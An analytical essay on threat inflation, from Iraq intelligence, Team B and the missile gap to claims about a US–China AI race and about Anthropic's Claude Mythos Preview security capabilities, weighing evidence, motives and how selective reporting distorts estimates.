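Kaufmann thinks the Bush administration won the debate over Iraq partly by changing the question. Until 2002 the debate was about whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region, and most experts thought it could. Officials then began asking whether Saddam Hussein might attack Americans directly or arm terrorists to do so. When people judge a policy on more than one issue, the side that keeps losing on one can win by making another more important. Many supporters of containment had no settled view on the new question and split over it.

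The White House also controlled which intelligence the public saw. Shortly before Congress voted, it released part of the October estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents, which stayed secret until July 2003. It also had an advantage in public trust, since 52 per cent of Americans said in a December 2002 poll that they would trust the administration over the inspectors, and 36 per cent said the reverse.

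The institutions that should have tested the case did little. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none of them challenged the claims about a nuclear threat. A study of two weeks of network television news in early 2003 found that more than half of the 393 quoted sources were American officials, and only 4 per cent were Americans who expressed doubts. Kaufmann's last factor is the shock of the 11 September 2001 attacks, which made people less sceptical of anything that promised safety.

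The official inquiries found serious mistakes in the intelligence agencies, so he went too far when he wrote that the errors did not come from them. His account is more convincing about why nobody corrected those mistakes in public. He also warned that a single case cannot show how often such failures happen.

Ronald Krebs, another political scientist, debated the causes with Kaufmann in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005). *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (The Duck of Minerva, 2005) summarises Krebs's view: the opposition could not have won once the administration had chosen war. If so, publishing the forty caveats would have changed little. Later polls give this some support. In early 2004, months after the dissents became public, 57 per cent of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. But people who have already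 backed a war have a reason to keep believing the case for it, so these polls cannot show what effect publishing the caveats would have had in October 2002.

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that threats are inflated because the cost of weapons is spread across all taxpayers while the gains go to a few. Cato is a libertarian think tank that favours a smaller American military role, so the argument suits its politics, but the logic is standard economics. A weapons programme costing $1 billion costs each American about $3. Few people will study missile estimates to save $3, while the contractor and the service that wants the weapon can afford full-time experts. Most of what the public hears about the threat therefore comes from people who gain if it is large.

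This should be worse for national security than for most subjects, because few people outside government can find out what a foreign army has. A fear can also outlast its cause, because the organisations that grew up to meet a danger still need a purpose when the danger shrinks. People can exaggerate a threat without lying. In Cato's example, someone warns a beginner on a gentle slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling true stories of deaths in the Canadian Rockies.

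Groups with rival interests can correct each other's exaggerations. If the army exaggerates an enemy's strength to win funding, the air force may dispute the figures to protect its own budget. The American Army and Navy disputed estimates of Soviet missiles during the missile gap debate, but mostly in secret footnotes that voters never saw.

Similar incentives exist outside defence. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, applies the idea of threat inflation to "technopanics", which are intense public, political and academic reactions to a new medium or device, especially one that young people use. He points out that frightening stories attract readers and that campaign groups raise money by describing a growing problem. For example, an American child-protection charity repeatedly valued the online trade in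 child abuse images at $20 billion a year but could produce no evidence for the figure. He also uses the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "baptists and bootleggers" for alliances between people who want a rule on principle and people who profit from it. The phrase refers to bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which pleased both groups.

These incentives explain why someone might exaggerate a danger, but they do not show that the danger is small. Thierer included warnings of catastrophic cyber-attacks among his examples of inflated fear. Four years later, the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world and caused damage usually estimated at about $10 billion. The harm was serious, though it fell short of the "digital Pearl Harbor" that some had predicted.

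Mueller (2005) argues in *Simplicity and Spook* that the United States has habitually exaggerated foreign threats since 1945. After the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948, many people expected coups in Italy and France too. In 1960 the CIA calculated that the Soviet economy might be three times the size of the American one by 2000. John F. Kennedy thought that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by 1964, but by the end of that year five had tested one.

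A collection of failed alarms cannot give a failure rate, because it leaves out the alarms that were justified and the dangers nobody noticed. People may also have prevented some of the dangers they feared. Governments worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, negotiated a treaty against it in 1968. But this does not excuse every failed forecast in Mueller's collection. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving inevitably towards a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it.

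Mueller admits that Americans had underestimated Japan before Pearl Harbor, and suggests that the shock made them overcorrect. He also thinks that exaggerating the danger of war helped lead people to misjudge Hitler. In the 1930s many people believed another great war would wipe out humanity, and concluded that Hitler could not be willing to risk one.

### Sincere mistakes and the charge of hindsight

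Thrall and Cramer group explanations of threat inflation into four families: domestic politics, uncertainty, psychology, and national identity, which affects what kinds of enemy a society finds believable. The psychological work helps explain how people exaggerate threats without knowing it. In the "fundamental attribution error", people attribute others' actions to character and their own to circumstances. A government may thus see a rival's new missiles as proof of aggression and its own as a response to provocation. People also tend to believe whatever protects their pride or justifies what they have already done, so an official can serve his own interests while sincerely believing he serves the country's.

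The right remedy depends on why a threat was inflated. Disclosing who paid for a study may help against self-interested exaggeration, but it does nothing about an analyst's unconscious bias. Realists, who see the charge of inflation as largely a product of hindsight, think better intelligence can reduce the problem only somewhat, because officials have to act before they have proof.

The economist Robert Lerman wrote about the Iraq war in an exchange of letters to the *Financial Times* in June 2003, *Justification for war is akin to 1940s thinking on USSR* (Lerman and Megoran, 2003). He asked whether Britain and the United States should have been 20 to 25 per cent, 50 per cent or 95 per cent confident about Iraq's weapons before acting, and compared the war to the cost of insurance against a catastrophe.

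He was right that action does not always require a high probability. If preventing a disaster costs one-fifth as much as the disaster would, and the prevention works, it is worth paying for at any probability above 20 per cent. That justifies acting on a 25 per cent chance, but not describing the chance as a certainty. A government can say that it puts the chance at one in four and considers that enough to act on, without inflating the threat, and voters can decide whether they agree. They also need an honest estimate of what prevention will cost. Kaufmann notes that the administration said the occupation of Iraq would be short and cheap.

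### How a true estimate can mislead

Even without bias or dishonesty, the public can get an inflated figure if it hears only some of the estimates. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and five analysts independently estimate the number. Their errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, so about two-thirds of all estimates fall between 50 and 150. If the exercise were repeated many times, the highest of the five estimates would average:

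100 + 1.163 × 50 ≈ 158

The figure 1.163 is the average of the highest of five random draws from a standard bell curve. The highest estimate is below the truth only if all five are, which happens once in 32 times. The effect grows with the number of analysts:

| Number of analysts | Average of the lowest estimate | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 72 | 128 |
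| 5 | 42 | 158 |
| 10 | 23 | 177 |

Suppose a country has 100 missiles, and five honest, unbiased analysts independently estimate the number, each with a typical error of 50. If an editor reports only the highest estimate, readers will, on average, think there are over 150 missiles. Someone who sees all five estimates can average them, which reduces the typical error to about 22. Congressional Democrats who had heard only the Air Force's missile forecasts could not do this, and the public could not do it in October 2002, when it saw the alarming parts of the intelligence estimate on Iraq without the dissents.

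Real analysts often read the same reports, so their errors overlap. If half the variance of each error is common to all five, the highest estimate averages about 141 instead of 158. The overlap makes selecting the highest estimate less harmful, but it also makes averaging less useful, because the average then has a typical error of about 39.

The table also applies to understatement. A company that publishes only the most reassuring of five equally good studies will understate a danger as much as a newspaper that prints only the most alarming one overstates it. As more people publish forecasts, the most extreme forecast will tend to be further from the truth, even if the forecasters are no less accurate.

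### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, which became known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet aims and forces. Its sponsors had a reasonable complaint, because the agencies had overestimated Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap and then underestimated them. In 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, had expected no more than 900. According to Garthoff, the estimators wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a force about the size of the American one or smaller.

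Hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed Team B. They considered the estimates of 1974 and 1975 complacent, and wanted to give the same secret data to outsiders chosen for their more sceptical view of Soviet aims. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the main panel, and its advisers included Paul Wolfowitz, who later helped make the case for invading Iraq. Meanwhile, some of the board's members were helping to organise the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow.

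Team B treated missing evidence much as some analysts had during the missile gap. American missile submarines were relatively safe because they were hard to hear, and the panel worried that the Soviet Union might find a way to detect them without sound. Intelligence officers had found no sign of such a system, and the panel regarded this as ominous. As with the missile sites, failing to find a hidden weapon could not make it more likely to exist, and the threat never appeared.

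Many of the panel's other claims were also wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel overestimated the bomber's range and the accuracy of the latest Soviet missiles. It predicted a mobile missile-defence system that the Soviet Union never fielded. It criticised the official estimators for expecting only a small force of SS-16 mobile missiles, but in the end there were none. It also reported an intense military build-up, unrestrained by the needs of the civilian economy. CIA analysts found in 1982 that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown.

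Garthoff is openly hostile to Team B, but these figures do not depend on his opinion of it. All the errors he lists made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. This fits one of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation, a run of worst-case answers to largely unrelated questions.

Pipes continued to defend the exercise, arguing that the CIA's analysts had credited Soviet leaders with American ideas about deterrence, while Soviet generals took seriously the possibility of fighting and winning a nuclear war. His criticism of the analysts has some merit, since a similar assumption had contributed to the low missile forecasts of the 1960s. Garthoff concedes that nobody can fully resolve what Soviet leaders believed, but says no evidence has emerged that they ever thought they could win such a war. Even if Pipes was right about the analysts' assumptions, that did not make his panel's bomber and missile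 figures more accurate.

Team B had little effect on the official estimates, but someone quickly leaked its conclusions to the press, where they helped opponents of détente. The official estimates were often too high anyway. From 1978 to 1985, even the low end of the official range for Soviet long-range warheads was above the true number. Yet nobody recruited an opposing team that thought the official figures were too high, although on several weapons such a team would have been closer to the truth.

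### Who says AI is dangerous, and who says China is

AI companies can gain from alarm. They may avoid regulation by warning that it will let China win, or bring about rules that hurt their competitors by warning that AI itself is dangerous.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents the warnings about China. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

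The warning about SB 1047 would have been true only if the tests delayed American developers by more than their lead over Chinese ones, and Chinese developers avoided comparable delays. Someone could have estimated both, but the slogan included no figures for either. The bill also applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have affected most start-ups.

OpenAI used the argument more widely. Its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in connection with every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer also repeats a *New Yorker* report that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge secret project to build general AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the story was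 a sales pitch.

Companies draw different policy conclusions from competition with China. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites China as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the restrictions misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Each position suits the company that holds it. Politicians also invoke the threat from China, and *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) treats this as one example of a long tradition in both parties of persuading through fear. Some of the people who warn about China are sincere, as Transformer accepts, and whether China is racing to build general AI has to be judged from evidence about China, whoever benefits from the claim.

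The opposite accusation is that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) calls 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for panics about the technology. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI at the time, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In regulatory capture, an industry or a single company bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

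Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported California's 2025 transparency act, which exempts firms with annual revenue below $500 million. This answers the complaint about start-ups well, but Anthropic could still gain on large competitors that had spent less on safety, and warnings about dangerous models could also advertise powerful ones. Sacks also had interests at stake. Transformer lists him as an investor in Meta and xAI, which compete with Anthropic. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder has close links with Anthropic.

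### A motive is not evidence of exaggeration

Almost everyone in this debate has an interest in the outcome, so interest alone is not a reason to reject a claim. The Army and Navy had budgets to protect when they gave low estimates of Soviet missiles, yet their estimates were the closest to the truth. If a company would give a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and the same is true of the official denials of red mercury. Readers have to examine the tests, documents or arguments that the company offers.

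The dispute between Jervis and Powers over Iraq shows how a charge of bias can be tested. Powers held that anyone who knows what a president wants knows what the CIA is doing. Jervis looked for a case where the evidence did not support what the White House wanted, and chose the supposed alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which the CIA had declined to confirm. Pressure therefore did not determine everything the agencies wrote, though Jervis accepted that it affected them shortly before the invasion, when analysts stopped resisting a war they thought inevitable.

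Timing can also help show whether a stated fear is sincere or self-interested. According to Transformer, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them, so their fear seems to predate the company. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was courting the Chinese government in 2016, but by 2018 he was telling the Senate that restrictions on American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. The change suited Meta, but China had also announced an ambitious national AI plan in between. Even a sincere early belief can become harder to give up once a business depends on it.

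A gap between what a company knows and what it publishes would be better evidence of exaggeration. Internal messages might show that staff thought a danger was much smaller than their employer said, or that lobbyists had no estimate of how much a law would delay American models. A company might also have run ten tests and announced only the most frightening or most comforting result. Outsiders could detect this if developers listed every test they had begun, including unpublished ones.

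## Claims about rival countries' AI programmes

In 2017, while seeking billions of dollars for OpenAI, Sam Altman claimed to American intelligence officials that China had a secret "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the *New Yorker* in April 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.

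*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main passages. Altman made the claim about China's efforts at several meetings. When officials pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." After one meeting he promised to send proof but never did. After looking into the claim, one official called it a "sales pitch." Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way.

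Other outlets retold the story with more certainty. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, wrote that intelligence officials had found no evidence of such a project. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, wrote that one official thought Altman had "made it all up". The official's quoted words do not show this, since a salesman may believe a rumour that helps him sell. All these accounts rest on the same profile, so they do not confirm it.

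If the profile is right, Altman inflated the threat whether or not he believed in it, because he stated as fact a claim he supported only with hearsay. The claim was not absurd, since China's government published a plan that same year to lead the world in AI by 2030, and anyone who knew of the plan could easily imagine a secret project behind it. The officials handled the story better than the Defense Intelligence Agency had handled Curveball's, because they asked Altman how he knew and someone checked.

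### Faking AI, and copying the fake

Missy Cummings, an American engineer and former Navy pilot, has argued that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2022 article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes her warning that other countries might then try to copy "potentially unachievable capabilities, at great effort and expense". She concludes that a reputation for AI capability may matter as much as the capability itself.

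Suppose a navy announces software that can find any submarine. A rival cannot inspect a program on a guarded computer the way it can photograph a missile silo, and a filmed demonstration may have had human operators off camera. The announcement costs almost nothing, but the rival may spend years and billions of dollars trying to match the claimed software. Khrushchev's bluff about missile production was harder to stage because it needed real rockets, which the Americans could track.

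A country that races to match a rival's imagined programme may also succeed in building the real thing. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb did so because they feared a German one. According to the *Bulletin*, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his armaments chief and physicists estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The United States built its bomb, at a cost of 0.4 per cent of its economic output in 1944, and Soviet spies stole secrets that sped up their own country's bomb. The American fear was not threat inflation, because the scientists had little intelligence about Germany and, according to the same article, were right to go ahead in 1942. But their mistake about Germany still brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

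Analysts cannot avoid error by discounting every foreign claim about AI by a fixed amount. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people overestimate how well it works, and "trust gaps" that can come later, when they underestimate it. A discount that suited a military demonstration in 2018 could lead analysts to dismiss a working system in 2026.

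### What outsiders can count

Satellites could settle the missile gap because a launch site is large, fixed and built for one purpose. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and they add that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A trained model is a computer file, which its owner can copy at almost no cost, so the number of models a country has means very little. The same data centre can also serve a shopping website or a weapons laboratory. Analysts have to rely on indirect measures:

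| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | How much training a country can do, and how many copies of a model it can run | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and what the chips are doing |
| Spending | How much priority a government or company gives to AI | Differences in prices, and what the money buys |
| Published models | What a developer can already do, since outsiders can test them | Models the developer keeps to itself |
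| Benchmark scores | How models compare on the same tasks | Untested abilities, and training aimed at the test |

Counting a country's chips is the closest equivalent to counting its missiles. Nobody can train or run a large model without chips, and large numbers of them need buildings and power supplies that are visible in satellite images.

Spending figures are easy to misuse. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Yet the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Wang's figure might be right for some kind of government spending and badly wrong for total spending, so nobody can test it without knowing whose money it covers.

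Military spending on AI can also suggest an arms race when viewed alone but not when compared with the whole defence budget. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises the argument of Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, that the competition fails the standard test for an arms race because military spending on AI is far below the abnormal growth rates that mark one. He sees an ordinary security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. The Pentagon's requests for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year, but the 2024 figure was only about 0.2 per cent of its total request.

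### Whether China is racing to build AGI

People who talk about an AI race may mean that Chinese companies are close behind American ones, that those companies want to build AGI, or that the Chinese state is running a crash programme to build it first. There is good evidence that some Chinese companies want AGI and can compete with American ones, but the evidence for a state crash programme is weak.

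China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), as Transformer points out. It aims to spread AI through industry, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI by the American method would need.

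The published plans are weak evidence, because a government with a secret AGI project would probably leave it out of them. The absence of centralised computing is stronger evidence, because a project as large as the biggest American ones would need huge numbers of chips, builders and power stations, which would be hard to hide. Roland Inlow of the CIA reasoned the same way about the workers and factories behind 500 Soviet missiles. A smaller project inside existing data centres would be much easier to miss.

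Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the two countries are racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing for lasting dominance. But Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped write the research behind the Transformer article, so the two works are not independent sources.

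Chinese developers' modest spending may reflect a shortage of chips and money more than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would not make sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, a larger supply of chips could change their strategy quickly. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, disagree with the American approach on scientific grounds. They argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

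The heads of several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have nevertheless said that they want to build AGI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The evidence for the race between companies is stronger, and such a race can happen without a government plan. Companies in both countries have commercial reasons to release better models quickly, and many would do so even if the other country had no AI industry. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* calls this pattern parallel modernisation, as opposed to a competition in which each side reacts to the other.

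Chinese developers have shown that they can compete. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and David Sacks said it showed that the race was "very competitive", Transformer reports. Sacks was using the model to argue for looser rules, but anyone could check his claim by downloading R1 and testing it.

Some of rival countries' progress may depend on American models. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, lists adversaries "stealing or distilling American models" among the threats from AI. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can bring a developer much closer to the leader, but it cannot put that developer ahead by itself. Better protection of American models would be a useful test of how much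 Chinese developers rely on distillation, because they should fall further behind if they rely on it heavily.

### What a gap in test scores leaves out

Researchers can express the gap between two countries' models in months. A three-month lag means roughly that the follower now scores what the leader scored three months ago. The size of the lag depends on the test, because a developer may be close behind in one subject and much further behind in another.

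The comparison also depends on which models the researchers choose. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. Comparing open models with closed ones is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because American companies release open-weight models too.

Unreleased models could change the picture completely. Suppose that the best public Chinese model is three months behind the best public American one, that an American laboratory has a private model six months ahead of the best public American one, and that a Chinese laboratory has one two months ahead of the best public Chinese one. The real gap would then be:

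3 + 6 − 2 = 7 months

If the Chinese laboratory had the six-month private lead and the American one the two-month lead, China would be a month ahead:

3 + 2 − 6 = −1 month

Outsiders know very little about how far unreleased models in the United States and China are ahead of each country's public ones, so a claim that China is secretly ahead, or hopelessly behind, needs evidence beyond public benchmark scores.

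A better model does not automatically make a country more dangerous. Siskind told The Cipher Brief that "there isn't one AI threat, there's a whole portfolio", which includes influence operations, cyberattacks and military uses. A small benchmark gap is some evidence about a rival's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because attackers can use a model almost at once. It is much weaker evidence about the rival's armed forces, which would also have to build AI into their weapons and train people to use it.

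### How far the missile-gap comparison holds

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, challenges the idea of an AI arms race in CNAS's podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (2025). An article in the *Bulletin* compares warnings of an "AI gap" with the missile gap. According to the article, the American rush to build missiles hastened the point at which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

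The comparison with Cold War assessments of the Soviet Union works well for intentions. American analysts misjudged Soviet plans by assuming that Soviet leaders thought as they did, an error known as mirror-imaging, and many Americans now assume that Beijing shares Silicon Valley's goal of reaching AGI first. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the publication Transformer that the greatest danger of describing AI development as a race was that policymakers would work from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's priorities.

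The comparison with the missile gap is much weaker for capabilities. Outsiders can download Chinese models and test them, whereas they could not examine the Soviet missile force. Believers in the missile gap also thought the Soviet Union was ahead or soon would be, when in 1961 the United States had about ten times as many missiles. Most warnings about China are that it is close behind and might overtake the United States, which is much easier to support.

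The *Bulletin* article also shows how a sceptic can be too reassuring. It said in 2022 that the United States and its partners dominated the supply of chips, important AI research and talent, and that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed after graduating. Those advantages, even if real, did not stop DeepSeek from releasing R1 about three years later. The article warned against complacency, but a reader who took the advantages as proof of a safe lead would have underestimated China.

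### How a false belief can start a real race

A country that wrongly believes its rival is racing may speed up, and the rival may then decide that it has to race too. A simple game shows when this can happen. The numbers are invented values that a country might place on each outcome:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

The country would most like both sides to hold back, but it fears being the only one to do so. If it thinks the rival will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5. A government that puts *p* at 0.2 should hold back, since that is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.6. If an alarmist persuades it that *p* is 0.7, it should race, since racing is worth 1.6 and holding back 1.2. The rival sees this, makes the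 same calculation and races as well. Both end up with 1 instead of 4, and the rival's decision to race appears to confirm the alarmist's claim.

A false belief has this effect only if winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Suppose the winner could dominate the world for good, so that winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does, so estimates of the rival's plans make no difference. Rendall and colleagues think winning is worth much less than it seems, because developers in a hurry may lose control of what they build. If the winner had a 30 per cent chance of losing control, and that outcome counted as zero, the value of winning would fall from 5 to 3.5, and beliefs about the rival would matter again.

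A third party could profit from such a race. According to the *New Yorker* profile, OpenAI executives discussed a "countries plan" in 2017, under which governments such as China's and Russia's might bid against one another for the company's technology. Landymore reports that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a "prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". The company dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Greg Brockman, the co-founder who had promoted it, says he was not serious.

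There are some signs that talk of a race is affecting policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark does not show that Beijing changed its policy. Washington has also not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

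*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers are using the supposed arms race, along with speculative fears of extinction, as a pretext for discarding established safety thresholds. Rendall and colleagues share the worry about safety but take the danger of extinction seriously. The arms race and the danger of extinction depend on different evidence, so a person can think that only one of them is inflated.

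In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) want the US government to plan now for the hardest outcomes from AI so that it isn't caught unprepared, while admitting that nobody knows how the technology will develop. They point out that the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine all upset American presidents' plans. Policymakers could have foreseen many of the underlying trends, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes. Such planning for AI requires only the belief that China might be racing.

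Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024 and urged the United States to compete fiercely. He argued that a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to work on safety, and negotiate international rules from a position of strength. China's current plans do not refute this, because Beijing could change them. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would neither attack first nor refuse the American terms, and that the American government would care enough about safety to use its lead that way. The size of the lead also matters, because a country only a few months ahead would have very little time for safety work.

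Assuming the worst also leads to conflicting policies when more than one disaster is possible. If the worst case is a secret Chinese lead, the United States should speed up its AI development, but if the worst case is that whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it, speeding up makes that disaster more likely.

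## What companies, incident reports and the press say AI models can do

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company would not put on general sale because it thought the model was too good at breaking into software. The company said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave early access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others, so that they could repair their products before other developers built equally capable models.

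Nobody outside China could test the rumour of a secret Chinese AI project, but outsiders could check much of what Anthropic said about Mythos, and did so over the next eight months.

### What Anthropic showed in April

The technical evidence came from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic. Their clearest comparison used flaws in the Firefox browser that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found. Opus turned those flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

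According to a footnote, the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Both models had this advantage, so the test was good evidence that Mythos was better than Opus, but much weaker evidence of danger to someone using Firefox with the sandbox on.

Carlini and colleagues also reported one browser attack that got past such barriers, but outsiders could not examine it. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. The team admitted that this made some of its claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some withheld documents, which will let anyone confirm later that the documents existed in April. The fingerprints do not reveal what the documents contain, and the team pointed out that the files could be empty.

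Some newspapers went well beyond this evidence. In the *New York Times*, Thomas Friedman wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving early, "at least in this area". He warned that if the tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country could hack any major infrastructure system. Carlini and colleagues had searched for flaws by running copies of programs in isolated containers, which is very different from attacking a power grid whose staff are trying to stop the intruder.

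### Small models and a test with hints

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the sandbox had been off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. He was right that the sandbox was off in the Firefox test, but that objection does not apply to the separate attack that Anthropic withheld.

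The claim about small models came from an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells its own system for finding software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, describes how AISLE took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code and showed it to eight small or cheap models. All eight spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

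Finding a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. AISLE also gave the models hints about what to look for. Fort said plainly that the experiment did not show open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw by themselves from start to finish, but many people who cited the experiment left this out.

A reader then asked whether the small models could tell when a flaw had been fixed. Fort showed six of them the faulty FreeBSD code three times each, and they raised the alarm in all 18 runs. When he showed them the repaired code, they still raised it in 12 of 18. Suppose that one piece of code in 100 has a serious flaw, and that the models behave this way on all of it. They would flag the one flawed piece and two-thirds of the 99 sound ones:

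1 + 66 = 67 alarms, of which one is real

The six models varied widely around that average, and one made no mistakes. The sample was also small, at 18 runs on one function. But a model that flags most code as dangerous will also flag code with a real flaw, even if it can't tell flawed code from safe code.

Semgrep, another security company, repeated the exercise without hints. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a security tester's essay on the forum LessWrong, Semgrep pointed several models, including Opus 4.6, at the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None correctly identified either flaw. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it was not neutral either, but its test was closer to what Mythos had done.

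Commentary made the single AISLE experiment look like several. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, credited it first to the head of Hugging Face, who had only been quoting it, and then to Fort as a separate finding. He also cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws. The LessWrong essay notes that Schneier advises AISLE and cited its research as his main evidence in a video. The American agencies made the same mistake with Curveball when they counted repetitions of his claims as confirmation.

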